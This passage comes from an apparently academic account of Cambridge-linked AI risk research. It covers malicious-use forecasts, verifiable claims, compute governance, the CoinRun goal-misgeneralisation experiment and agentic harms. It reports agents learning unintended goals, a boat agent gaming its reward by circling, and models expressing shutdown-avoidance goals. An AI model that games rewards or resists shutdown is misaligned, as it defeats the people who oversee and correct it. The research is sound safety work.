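
Brundage and colleagues made four general recommendations:

- Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to investigate and prevent misuse, and should avoid rules that hold back research without a matching benefit.
- AI researchers should let the risk of misuse influence what they study, and should warn the relevant people when they can foresee a harmful application.
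- The field should borrow good practice from areas with longer experience of dual-use problems, such as computer security.
- More kinds of people should join the discussion, from civil society and national security experts to the general public.

The first two came out of a concern that participants raised in Oxford. Policymakers often lack a deep understanding of the technology and may write bad rules as a result. Researchers may avoid the subject because they fear that associating their field with crime or terrorism will damage its reputation, reduce its funding or bring regulation too early. The two problems make each other worse, since policymakers who get no help from researchers are more likely to write the rules that researchers fear.

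Cambridge would have been a natural place to try the remedy because it had both kinds of researcher. The Cambridge authors instead worked with engineers from elsewhere, which helped the report but did not improve relations between the university's own departments and the centres.

The report also set out four areas for research, mostly as questions. One was what AI could learn from cybersecurity. The report gave special weight to red teaming, in which specialists attack an organisation's own systems to find the weak points first. Other questions were whether mathematical proofs could guarantee some properties of an AI system, whether researchers should report its vulnerabilities confidentially before publishing them, and whether chips could include security features that prevent copying or make audits easier.

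Openness was the most contentious area. Machine learning researchers normally publish their results in full, often with code, and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* accepted that this had clear benefits. It asked whether some findings should go through a risk assessment before publication, or be shared only with trusted organisations. A company could also let customers use a system through an online service without handing over the system. The report cautioned against using security as an excuse for commercial secrecy, and said that anyone who withheld results should give public reasons.

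The other two areas were a culture of responsibility, including education, ethical standards and whistleblower protection, and a mixture of technical and policy measures. One question in the last group was whether governments or others could monitor the inputs to AI, such as hardware, data and talent. Governance researchers later took this question much further.

Most of this research needs both kinds of expertise. An engineer can determine whether a secure chip is feasible, but somebody else has to work out who should hold the keys and what law would apply. The report ended with a list of questions, not a funded programme, so nobody at Cambridge or elsewhere had a duty to take them up. According to the report, further work would require commitment and more public and private money.

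The report's long-term assessment was mixed. It predicted that defenders would probably do well where the solution was visible, required little coordination and suited existing incentives. Large technology companies, for instance, have strong incentives to protect their customers. Small firms, poorer states and individuals would depend on protection others built into common products. People would probably remain easier to manipulate than computers were to hack, even after years of effort to protect both.

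### Reception and the charge of speculation

The report got wide coverage in its first week. The University of Cambridge promoted it in strong terms in *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, which described a "clear and present danger" and a forecast of rapid growth in cybercrime over the next decade. The report itself is worded more cautiously, with many conditions and open questions. The university also featured it in *Research Horizons*.

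In a Wired article, *Why Artificial Intelligence Researchers Should Be More Paranoid*, Simonite (2018) observed that people who could build AI had become the most prized workers in technology, and wrote that the report asked them to accept moral burdens as well. Vice noted that AI still failed at mundane tasks such as telling a turtle from a gun. This was a fair check on talk of superhuman machines, but it also supports part of the report's case, because a system that confuses turtles and guns is dangerous if an attacker can cause the confusion on purpose.

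Alan Smeaton, who directed a data analytics centre at Dublin City University, came closest to calling the exercise speculative. In Silicon Republic's *State surveillance and automated warfare* (2018), he called the report valuable and timely, largely because so many important organisations had backed it. But he thought it impossible to regulate uses of AI, because nobody can anticipate what people will do with a new technology, which left only science fiction such as the television series *Black Mirror*. He would have liked the report to distinguish between what governments can and cannot regulate about the personal data AI systems use.

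The columnist Kenan Malik made a different complaint in *Worry less about the march of the robots, more about techno panic* (The Guardian, 2018). He welcomed the report as an improvement on apocalyptic fears because it described sharper forms of familiar problems, but he thought its examples lacked perspective. Photoshop, he argued, had existed for 30 years and had made the public more sceptical of pictures. People believed false stories because society had fragmented, and better forgeries would not change that. If a robot could carry a bomb up to a minister, so could a person, and the fault would lie with the building's security. Terrorists had moved towards cruder methods, such as driving cars into crowds, while the authorities worried about exotic ones.

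Malik's point about terrorists is his strongest. The report derives threats from what AI makes possible, and that method cannot show which possibilities attackers will choose when using a car is cheaper and simpler. His comparison with Photoshop is weaker, because the report's concern was the falling cost of convincing forgeries and their spread to video and voices. The report also conceded that propaganda works without AI. The robot attack would not attract the same people as a human bombing, because a human bomber has to be present and will probably die or be caught, while the robot's owner may escape.

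He also feared that restricting some research to a select few people and institutions, or accepting more state surveillance in exchange for safe AI, might produce a dystopia of its own. The authors had raised restricting research as a question and had listed surveillance among the threats, but several of their ideas would give more power to large companies and governments. They recognised this in the case of technology companies, whose protection would increase the concentration of data and power.

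The report partly answered the charge of speculation in advance. It offered its scenarios as illustrations, relied on published experiments where possible, and acknowledged that its authors disagreed on many points. It mainly argued that such uncertainty "should not paralyse us from taking precautionary action today". It cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists responded to the risks of recombinant DNA by promoting research on safer containment methods and a pause in some experiments. Ó hÉigeartaigh said in the university's announcement that hype about AI had exceeded the facts for decades but no longer did. Brundage told AFP that the outcome would depend mostly on human choices.

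This is a good argument for preparing early, since red teaming and better education have few drawbacks and would be useful even if the worst attacks never came. It is less persuasive for measures with real drawbacks, such as withholding research. Justifying those requires some estimate of how likely and how harmful the misuse would be, which the report does not give.

### Testing the forecasts

The lack of numbers also makes it hard to judge how accurate the report's predictions were, and even their deadline is uncertain. The report covered the five years to early 2023, but at the launch, Ó hÉigeartaigh spoke of the next five to ten years, which would extend to 2028. An attack in 2025 or 2026 would fall after the first deadline but before the second.

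The broadest forecast in "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" was that attempts to misuse AI would increase as AI became more common. The paper more or less acknowledged that this was a very safe prediction by comparing AI with electricity and computer networks, which criminals also adopted. A growing number of incidents would confirm the forecast, but would not show whether AI had made people less secure overall, because defenders would be using more AI too.

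The report's forecast about fabricated video was tested soonest. "Deepfakes", videos in which software replaces one person's face with another's, appeared in late 2017 while the authors were still writing, and they added a passage calling the videos an early sign that people might soon be unable to trust what they see. They had anticipated the technique but, at first, largely misjudged who the victims would be. The report treats fake video as a threat to politics, and its main example is a politician who seems to say something appalling, whereas the first deepfakes were mostly pornography. The authors noted that Reddit and other sites had begun to remove the material and had probably slowed its spread, and they drew a lesson about platforms from this, but they did not add sexual abuse to their list of threats.

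The report says that, as of early 2018, there was no publicly documented case of real attackers using AI in cyberattacks. It also cites a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, in which 62 per cent of respondents expected such attacks within 12 months. One well-documented case would show that attackers had begun to use AI. Testing the report's main claim, that AI would let attackers do more with the same skill and money, requires evidence about the cost and number of attacks, and investigators often cannot tell whether a message or program came from AI, human labour or simple automation. The report also predicts that AI will make attacks harder to trace. If that is correct, public records will tend to understate how often attackers use it.

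The forecast about drones is similarly hard to test. Groups such as Islamic State were already using remotely piloted drones in attacks, and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledged that this danger existed without AI. A rise in drone attacks could reflect cheaper hardware, so investigators would have to establish for each attack whether software or a pilot had guided the drone and chosen its target.

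## Policy reports written with Cambridge engineers, 2020 to 2024

Two years after the report on malicious use, several of its authors published another long policy report, this time with Adrian Weller as a co-author. By early 2024 he had written three publications with researchers from CSER and the Leverhulme Centre. The 2020 and 2021 publications propose ways for outsiders to check developers' claims about their AI systems. The 2024 report examines how governments could regulate AI through compute, the computing power needed to train and use AI systems.

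### Who did the work

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) has 59 authors. Avin, Belfield, Brundage, Gretchen Krueger and Jasmine Wang contributed equally and led the writing. Avin and Belfield gave both Cambridge centres as their affiliations, and the other three did all or part of their work at OpenAI. The remaining 54 authors are listed roughly in order of contribution and did not necessarily agree with the whole text. David Krueger, who was still in Montreal, is 34th, and Weller is 46th.

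The project began with a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019, whose 35 participants included Avin and Ó hÉigeartaigh but not Weller. Specialists later drafted the parts they knew best, so Weller may have worked on the passages about explaining AI decisions or detecting bias, but the report does not identify who wrote each part. Its acknowledgements include Umang Bhatt, Weller's doctoral student, for his input on earlier versions. According to Partnership on AI's *PAI Researchers Co-author Multistakeholder Report on Improving Verifiability in AI Development*, the co-authors came from more than 26 institutions, so Weller and the CSER researchers could have shared a title page without much direct contact.

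Weller had a larger part in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021), which condensed the report into a short article for the journal *Science*. Avin, the corresponding author, is listed first, followed by two groups. Members of each group contributed equally and are listed alphabetically. Weller is in the first group with Belfield, Brundage, Gretchen Krueger and Wang. David Krueger, by then at Cambridge, is in the second.

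The third publication, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), has 19 authors, eight of whom did most to shape it. Belfield is the only one of the eight from Cambridge. Avin and Weller are 16th and 17th on a list that runs approximately in order of contribution. The University of Cambridge announced that its Leverhulme Centre, CSER and Bennett Institute for Public Policy had co-led the report. This gave CSER and the Bennett Institute generous credit, since CSER's only listed author was Avin and the Bennett Institute's was Diane Coyle, who came last.

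| Publication | Authors | Leading authors from the centres | Weller's place | Affiliations printed for Weller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, 2020 | 59 | Avin, Belfield | 46th | University of Cambridge; Alan Turing Institute |
| Avin and colleagues, 2021 | 12 | Avin, Belfield | In the group of five after Avin | Department of Engineering; Leverhulme Centre; Alan Turing Institute |
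| Sastry and colleagues, 2024 | 19 | Belfield | 17th | University of Cambridge |

Only the Science article meets the definition of a joint paper on its printed affiliations alone, because David Krueger listed the Department of Engineering as one of his. The other two meet it only because Weller works in engineering, which their printed affiliations don't show.

The Science article's authors were funded separately. Avin had money from the Isaac Newton Trust and the Templeton World Charity Foundation, and David Krueger from Open Philanthropy. Weller had a Turing AI Fellowship and support from the Turing Institute, as well as Leverhulme Trust money through the Leverhulme Centre. No common grant required them to write anything else together. A small group of policy researchers did continue to collaborate. Avin, Belfield and Brundage co-wrote all three publications and the 2018 report.

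### What makes a claim verifiable

By 2019, more than 80 organisations had published ethical principles for AI. These principles are not binding, and outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company follows its own. The report by Brundage and colleagues drew a comparison with air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft because of the laws, institutions and technology that keep it safe, not because the manufacturer advertises its concern for safety. CSER promoted the report as a move "beyond principles" to mechanisms that let developers show they are behaving responsibly.

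"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) defines a verifiable claim as a statement precise enough to be shown false, for which people can produce evidence and arguments about how likely it is to be true. A company's promise to act in society's interests is almost impossible to check, while a promise to follow the data protocols it has specified is much easier, because an inspector can compare the protocols with what the company did.

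The report structures such checks using Claims, Arguments and Evidence, a method from the nuclear, aviation and defence industries. The claim is a statement about the system. The evidence may come from its design, from tests or from past experience. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and is the part people most easily leave out. For example, a thousand hours of safe driving in California is evidence about a driverless car, but an argument is still needed for why it applies to driving in a Norwegian winter.

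### Ten ways to support a claim

Four of the ten mechanisms concern institutions. Third-party auditors would examine material that a company will not publish and report whether the company's claims are accurate. The 2018 report had already favoured red teams, and Brundage and colleagues wanted those in different companies to share their methods because few developers had enough expertise. Bounties would pay outsiders who find bias or unsafe behaviour, as software companies already pay people who report security flaws. Developers would also share information about incidents in which their systems caused or could have caused harm. Because a company that admits a failure bears the embarrassment alone while everybody learns from it, Brundage and colleagues suggested that a neutral body collect the reports and remove the company's name.

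A harder question is whether auditors should be paid by the company they examine, the industry as a whole or the taxpayer. One option in the report is a regulatory market, in which a government sets the result it wants, such as a level of safety, and private bodies compete to design and run the oversight that achieves it. The report recommended only a task force to study how to conduct and fund audits, which suggests that these questions were still largely unsettled.

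Three mechanisms concern software. An audit trail is a log of the steps in building, testing and running a system, similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. Another is interpretability, the ability to explain a model's behaviour, though the authors warned that a clear explanation can be worse than none if it misrepresents what the model does. Privacy-preserving machine learning lets developers train a model while limiting what anyone can learn about the people in the data.

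One of these privacy methods, differential privacy, adds random noise to the data or the results. The report illustrates the idea with a survey in which each person tosses a coin to decide whether to answer truthfully or let a second toss choose the answer. Anyone who said yes can plausibly say that the coin chose it, but the noise still cancels out in a large group. If a proportion *p* of people would truthfully say yes, and the coins are fair, the expected proportion of recorded yeses is *p*/2 + 1/4. A researcher who records 40 per cent can estimate the true figure at 30 per cent without knowing whether any particular person told the truth.

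The last three concern hardware. A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer that protects data and programs even if an attacker gets into the rest of the machine. Ordinary processors had enclaves, but the specialised chips for machine learning generally did not. In one cited experiment, training a small image-recognition network inside an enclave increased the time for each pass through the training data from 12.3 to 12.9 minutes and reduced the network's accuracy from 92.4 to 90.8 per cent.

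The report also recommended that at least one AI laboratory measure the compute used for a single project in great detail. Developers had no standard method for this, and a good one would help auditors notice when a company owned far more computing power than its declared projects required. Finally, the report recommended that governments fund more compute for academics, who often could not afford to rerun a company's tests. This would help independent engineers as much as regulators, and it is one of the few proposals that could directly benefit a department such as Cambridge's.

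### Checking one claim from start to finish

Suppose a company sells loan-approval software to a bank and promises that "this system was tested for bias before release". The company could keep that promise by running almost any test. A checkable promise would specify the software version, the date of the test, the groups compared, the measure of bias and the largest acceptable difference.

One common measure is statistical parity, which requires the system to approve the same share of applicants from each group. If it approves 60 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women, the gap is 15 percentage points. Other measures compare the system's mistakes between groups, such as how often it rejects people who would have repaid. A system can do well on one measure and badly on another, so the company has to defend its choice of measure.

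The evidence would come from an audit trail containing the test data, the results, the date, and a record that ties them to the exact model on sale. The argument linking the test to the bank's customers would then need to show that the people in the test data resemble the bank's applicants, and that nobody altered the model between the test and the release.

An auditor could examine these records under a confidentiality agreement and repeat the test. After the release, academics or bounty hunters could submit invented applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. Outside tests matter because internal ones miss problems. Brundage and colleagues cite a study that found racial bias in a health care algorithm already affecting millions of patients.

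Each step can still go wrong. The company may have run twenty tests and logged the one that looked best. The test data may include too few people from a small minority to reveal a difference. Software that the auditor uses to explain the model's decisions may give misleading explanations, as Bhatt and Weller had shown in experiments with altered models. An auditor who depends on the company for future work has a reason to be lenient. The promise is only that a test took place, so it remains true even if the system failed.

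The authors acknowledged three broader limits. Narrow claims are easier to verify than general ones, but the public mostly cares about general ones, such as the claim that a system is fair. People may not bother to demand evidence, even when it is available. And when a claim proves false, the people the system harms may lack the power to force a change. For these reasons, they treated verification as a supplement to regulation.

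### What the Science article kept and changed

Avin and colleagues dropped the three mechanisms that concern hardware and sorted the other seven into two groups. Red teams, audit trails, interpretability and privacy methods help a developer improve its own work, while audits, bounties and incident sharing give outsiders a reason to evaluate that work and tell users what they find. The 2020 report had put red teams in the same category as audits. The new grouping makes it clearer that a company can adopt the first four mechanisms and the public will still have to rely on the company's own claims.

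The article puts more weight on consequences, arguing that an audit builds trust only if the auditors are trustworthy and a company that fails suffers for it. Competition law is also a recurring concern, because it can treat co-operation between rival companies as a conspiracy against their customers. The longer report notes that American courts have rejected safety as a defence for restricting competition. To avoid this problem, the article proposes giving shared work, such as red-teaming, to an independent third party, or letting governments set the common standards.

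By December 2021, some ideas in the 2020 report were coming into use. Twitter had offered rewards that July to researchers who found bias in its image-cropping software. The Partnership on AI was collecting public reports of failures in its AI Incident Database. The European Commission had proposed a law with requirements for audit trails, incident sharing and third-party auditors. The report may not have prompted these steps, since other researchers had also proposed bounties and audits.

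### Why compute might be governable

The 2018 report had raised the question of whether anyone could monitor the inputs to AI. An appendix to the 2020 report described hardware as "uniquely governable, at least in principle" because inspectors can count chips. Sastry and colleagues later argued this point at length in a paper with Belfield as one of three corresponding authors.

The report begins with the importance of compute to the most capable systems. The compute used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010, growing by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. Performance tends to improve smoothly as compute increases, a pattern researchers call scaling laws, though particular abilities can appear suddenly. A regulator who knows where the most compute is concentrated therefore has a rough idea of who could build the next advanced system.

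The authors argue that regulating the use of finished systems would not be enough, because running a single copy of a model takes far less computing power than training it. Once somebody steals or publishes a model, copies can run almost anywhere. Some models might do great harm from a single computer, for example by designing a pathogen. Training is easier to detect, and compute has four properties that help.

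- **Detectability.** Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can often see such a building, though not what the computers inside it are doing.
- **Excludability.** Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a data set after publication, and the American government failed in the 1970s when it tried to restrict a method of encryption.
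- **Quantifiability.** Chips have measurable speeds, so a regulator can set a limit in numbers. There is no comparable unit for the skill of a research team.
- **Supply chain concentration.** One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It depends on lithography machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML, and Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for designing the graphics processors in data centres.

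"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" (2024) rated compute high on detectability, excludability, quantifiability and the concentration of its supply chain. Data, algorithms and talent did not score high on any of the four. The concentration of the supply chain is the property most likely to change, because it depends on a few companies staying ahead and other countries failing to build their own industry.

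### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Visibility means knowing who is developing powerful AI. Governments could require AI developers and cloud computing companies to report large training runs. They could also keep an international register of advanced chips, each with its own identifier, to reveal smuggling. Sastry and colleagues discuss ways to learn what a data centre is doing without reading its customers' data. For example, a cluster that serves the public needs constant internet traffic, while one training a model mostly uses data stored on site.

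Allocation means changing who gets compute. A government could subsidise research on public health or climate, give academics time on public supercomputers, or help poorer countries that lack data centres. It could also try to slow or speed up AI development as a whole, or join others in one large international project. The report particularly emphasised funding defensive technology early so that, for example, better computer security would arrive before better hacking tools.

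Enforcement would use the hardware to stop people from breaking the rules. Chips could physically limit how many of them a developer can connect, or respond to remote controls that block prohibited uses. A risky training run might need the consent of several parties. These were the most speculative ideas in the report. The authors differed over which proposals in the whole report, if any, would be desirable, so it is difficult to treat it as a statement of policies that Weller or Avin supported.

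### Objections and replies

Heim, Anderljung and colleagues raised many of the objections to controls on compute themselves. Their summary for the Centre for the Governance of AI, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, opens with a warning that such controls could bring new risks to society.

Privacy is the most immediate concern. A government that can inspect what runs in a data centre may see medical records, business plans or political messages. Sastry and colleagues replied that the rules should cover only industrial quantities of AI chips and leave out personal devices and small users. Cloud companies already track how much computing power each customer uses for billing, and that may be enough to show that a customer has not carried out a large training run. Cryptographic logs could show more without revealing the customer's data. These measures address the privacy concern well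 for simple reporting but less well for detailed monitoring, because much of the technology was still at an early stage.

Controls on compute could also concentrate power. A regulator that collects reports from every leading developer would be a target for spies. Critics of licensing worried that established companies would shape the rules to keep out competitors. A few countries in the chip supply chain could also deny computing power to everyone else. The authors proposed legal and procedural safeguards, regular reviews, and imposing controls in advance only where the danger justified them. These measures would restrain a government that already respects its courts, but they offer much less protection against an oppressive one, which could do the most harm with a register of chips or a remote switch.

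The objection about efficiency challenges the basis of the proposal. As algorithms and chips improve, developers can reach the same capability with less money and less specialised hardware, so a threshold that covers every dangerous model in one year may miss some a few years later. Even without these improvements, specialised systems such as biology models may be dangerous with comparatively little compute.

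The report accepted this objection and recommended that governments revise their thresholds. It also recommended that they use the period in which the largest computers still have an advantage to build defences against what smaller ones will later be able to do. This second recommendation assumes that such defences are possible and that somebody pays for them in time. It supports using compute to delay the spread of dangerous abilities, but leaves open what to do afterwards. The report also conceded that compute is only a rough proxy for risk, and that direct measurements of a model's abilities could eventually support better rules.

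### What became law or practice

Some rules on compute predated the compute report. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. A year later, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required American companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences, and to share the results of their safety tests. It also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the general threshold in just under 12 days, though real training runs never achieve a machine's full theoretical speed.

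The order shows that a government could put compute thresholds into force, but the report cannot have caused it, because the order came four months earlier. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European proposal that Avin and colleagues had welcomed lasted longer. It became law in 2024 as the AI Act, whose duties take effect in stages over several years.

Public funding for academic compute also moved in the direction the 2020 report had recommended. By early 2024, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union all had programmes to provide public computing resources for AI, according to Sastry and colleagues. The American and British programmes were explicitly meant to narrow the gap between universities and companies.

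Third-party assessment had grown by January 2026 but was still voluntary, and only a few developers took part, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The assessors were a few private organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, and government bodies in the United States and Britain, and they mostly tested the AI systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* found no established precedents for examining a company's internal processes or its attitude to risk. That is a serious gap for a promise like the one about bias testing, because confirming it requires inspecting what the company did before the release as well as how the model behaves now.

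Six years after the 2020 report, buyers still had trouble telling careful developers from those that only appeared careful. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that the market therefore gives companies little reward for being trustworthy, and proposes independent certification that would combine existing checks into one signal. Its diagnosis resembles that of Brundage and colleagues, which suggests that the individual mechanisms spread faster than the system of incentives they were supposed to create.

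No Cambridge engineer, including Weller, is known to have published a policy report with researchers from either centre since February 2024. Weller co-wrote three publications in four years, which is more than an isolated collaboration. But he contributed substantially only to the Science article, and policy researchers at the centres, OpenAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI started and led the projects.

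## Research papers by Cambridge alignment researchers and the two centres

Weller was the engineer who worked on the policy reports, but the research papers on alignment came from David Krueger's group, which was in the Engineering Department until he left for Montreal. Members of the group wrote an argument about future harms with a CSER researcher in 2023, and a survey of unsolved problems with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as an adviser in 2024. The 2023 paper relied on the result of an experiment that two members had published earlier without co-authors from either centre.

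### The CoinRun experiment

A reinforcement learning program, called an agent, learns to repeat the actions that earn it a reward. Its designers can see how much reward it earns in training, but not what goal it has learned to pursue. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when its designers reward exactly the right thing. They presented the work at a leading machine learning conference in 2022.

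Their main test used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. Software keeps generating new levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers put it in random places that the agent could reach.

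The agent still avoided the enemies and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. In training, "move right" and "get the coin" had led to the same behaviour, and the first was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues called this goal misgeneralisation, to distinguish it from the more familiar failure in which a system becomes incompetent in new surroundings. A competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to do far more damage than an incompetent agent, which mostly causes accidents.

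To test whether the agent was heading for the end wall or simply moving right, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. A second part of the system, the critic, guided the agent's training by estimating how valuable each position was. It gave the highest values to positions just in front of the wall, whether or not a coin was there. The two parts had therefore learned different goals, and neither was the intended one.

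Other games gave similar results. After training in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner, a mouse went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent got points for opening chests in levels with twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, it made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half were useless.

The paper also gives a mathematical definition. Let τ be the sequence of states and actions that the system produces. One model treats the system as an agent pursuing some unknown reward function *R*, and adds up the probability of τ over all the candidates:

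*p*ₐ(τ) = Σ *p*ₐ(τ | *R*) × *η*(*R*)

Here *η*(*R*) is the probability assigned to each reward function in advance. A second model, *p*_d(τ), treats the system as a device that follows fixed rules without a goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the system earns little reward in the new environment and *p*ₐ(τ) is on average larger than *p*_d(τ), which means that its behaviour looks purposeful. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a system walking to the goal's old position was an agent, and about 0.07 for one that got stuck. The researchers acknowledged that the calculation soon becomes impossible in larger environments, so the method is more useful as a definition than as a safety test.

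In the game CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. A separate paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), replicated the original result and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. *CoinRun* (2023) claimed correct behaviour from an agent that had earned rewards only with the coin at the right. Unlike the original agent, that agent kept learning in the test levels, though without rewards. Varied training works well when designers know what to vary. The designers of the CoinRun experiment knew because they had created the ambiguity themselves, but the designers of a system for a hospital or a bank may not notice which features always occurred together in the training data.

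Only Lauro Langosco and Krueger gave Cambridge as their affiliation. The other authors were at Tübingen, Edinburgh and DeepMind, except for Jack Koch, who gave no institution. The project started outside Krueger's group. The authors met through the AI Safety Camp, which funded the work together with Open Philanthropy. Krueger joined after the first version was public, proposed the approach behind the mathematical definition and did much of the writing.

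### Four characteristics of agentic systems

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, used the CoinRun result to help argue that people may have trouble controlling AI systems after handing over important decisions to them, because a system trained on the correct objective can still do something quite different in a new environment. The paper appeared at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, where most research had dealt with harms caused by existing systems.

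Fourteen of the 22 authors gave Cambridge as their affiliation. John Burden named the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and the other 13 gave just the university. Those 13 included Weller, Krueger, Umang Bhatt and Katherine Collins, the four engineers with ties to the centres after Ghahramani. Weller acknowledged Leverhulme Trust money that came through the Leverhulme Centre. Shahar Avin of CSER commented on the project but was not an author.

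CSER's share of the work was probably small. The paper credits Alan Chan of Mila, Krueger and Tegan Maharaj of the University of Toronto with major contributions to the project's direction, and Chan, Maharaj and nine others with major contributions to the writing. Burden, Weller, Bhatt and Collins are in neither group. Most of the Cambridge writers were younger researchers, such as Langosco, who gave no affiliation with a centre.

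The authors identified four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination. They avoided a strict definition of an agent. In their example, someone writing a literature review with a search engine types queries, chooses papers, reads them and writes the text, while a more agentic system would need only the topic. The table applies each characteristic to both tools.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Search engine | Automatic reviewer |
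|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | The system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do it | The user chooses the queries and the papers | The user supplies only a topic |
| Directness of impact | Its actions affect the world without a person in between | The user reads every result before anything comes of it | It searches and writes unaided, though a person may still check the review |
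| Goal-directedness | It acts as if its designers had built it to achieve a measurable objective | It ranks pages for a single query | It works towards a finished review, perhaps one that readers would rate highly |
| Long-term planning | Its decisions depend on one another over time | It can treat each query separately | The first papers it reads affect what it looks for next |

The reviewer is more agentic on all four counts, but the difference is smallest for directness of impact, because it only produces a document. That difference would be larger if the system could also email the review to a minister or order a clinical trial. A factory robot may run for months without an operator, but it follows exact instructions and affects only the product in front of it, so the authors regarded it as autonomous but not agentic.

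Some researchers object to calling software an agent because the word can obscure the role of the people who built the system and profit from it. Chan and colleagues shared this concern but defended the term, arguing that people who rule out agency in machines will not notice when they are giving up their own. They also distinguished agency from blame. An employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, and a developer could be responsible for a system in much the same way. The comparison shows that a system can be an agent while its developer remains responsible, but this protects the public only if the law holds developers responsible. Chan and colleagues thought that the development of such systems was effectively unregulated.

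### From agency to harm

The argument also depends on companies continuing to build more agentic systems. The authors expected this because automation saves money, armed forces fear falling behind their rivals, and scientists gain prestige from impressive machines. Agency could also emerge as an unplanned by-product of making models larger. One objection was that AI products often fail at their tasks, which should discourage buyers. The authors replied that hype and heavy investment had led companies to release faulty products before. They did not claim that vastly more agentic systems were coming soon.

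Chan and colleagues described three kinds of harm:

- **Slow harms spread across society.** Many small decisions can add up to serious damage before anybody notices. For example, a single rent-setting algorithm may have helped to raise housing costs across the United States. A recommendation system that earns rewards for long-term engagement has an incentive to change what its users want, so that they become easier to please.
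- **Loss of collective control.** Separate organisations may each hand over a task because it is cheaper, until important decisions are out of human hands without anyone having chosen that outcome. Control could also pass to a small "coding elite" of executives, investors and engineers.
- **Harms that nobody has yet identified.** In the video game CoastRunners, an agent found that it could score highly by driving a boat in circles without finishing the race. Systems with very different goals might also find it useful to acquire money or resist being switched off.

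The boat agent failed for a different reason than the CoinRun agent did. Its designers had rewarded the wrong thing, and the agent exploited the mistake. Developers therefore have to reward the right thing and also check that the system has learned the intended goal.

The evidence is uneven. The rent-setting algorithm is evidence that delegating decisions to software on a large scale can hurt people, but not that agency caused the harm. The authors accepted that many of the harms attributed to social media came from systems without long-term planning, and that researchers disagreed about several of those harms. The evidence on goals such as avoiding shutdown was preliminary. In one experiment, a language model expressed such goals more often after further reinforcement learning, but a model that expresses a goal does not necessarily act on it.

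One proposed remedy was to ban systems above a certain level of agency from sectors such as energy, finance and health care. This would require a way to measure agency, which the authors left to future work. Another was to limit and track computing power, for which they cited the 2020 report that Avin and Belfield helped lead.

Software agents have since become common enough for researchers to study the people who supervise them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which cites the Cambridge paper, examines how software developers oversee their agents and the rules of thumb they use. Such research could help show when a human intermediary actually makes a system's impact less direct.

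### A research agenda with 42 authors

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024), a larger joint work from David Krueger's group, described 18 unsolved problems and more than 200 research questions about large language models, the systems behind modern chatbots. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for discussing alignment research, Krueger and Usman Anwar said that Anwar had conceived and led the project in the second year of his doctorate under Krueger. Each question was meant to be about the right size for a dissertation. The authors also wanted to counter the belief that academics could no longer do useful research on language models without a company's resources.

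They sorted the problems into three groups.

1. **Scientific understanding** contains seven challenges. Researchers do not know exactly how LLMs learn from examples in a user's request, which abilities a larger model will acquire, or how groups of models will behave together.
2. **Development and deployment methods** contains six. Training data include harmful text, later training may only hide bad behaviour, and users can trick models into ignoring their safeguards.
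3. **Sociotechnical challenges** contains five: choosing the values a model should follow, preventing misuse, making systems trustworthy, managing economic disruption and governing the technology.

All 13 challenges in the first two groups are technical. The authors put most social questions in a separate chapter to help readers navigate, and admitted that this made the technical and social problems look less connected than they are.

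The agenda does not show which parts the centres' researchers worked on. Six authors gave Cambridge as their affiliation: Anwar, Langosco, Krueger, Samuel Albanie, Giulio Corsi and Ó hÉigeartaigh. None named a department or centre, and all except Anwar and Langosco had advisory roles. Ó hÉigeartaigh most likely advised on governance, since that chapter cites his comparison of companies' safety policies with government guidance and a proposal he co-wrote for an international AI organisation. This is only a guess, because anyone writing about governance might have cited those papers.

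The agenda credits José Hernández-Orallo with a major contribution and gives his affiliation as the Universitat Politècnica de València. CSER also listed him as a research affiliate by January 2025. Two of the challenges concern measuring what models can do, which is his speciality, though he may have worked on others as well.

#### Overseeing agents

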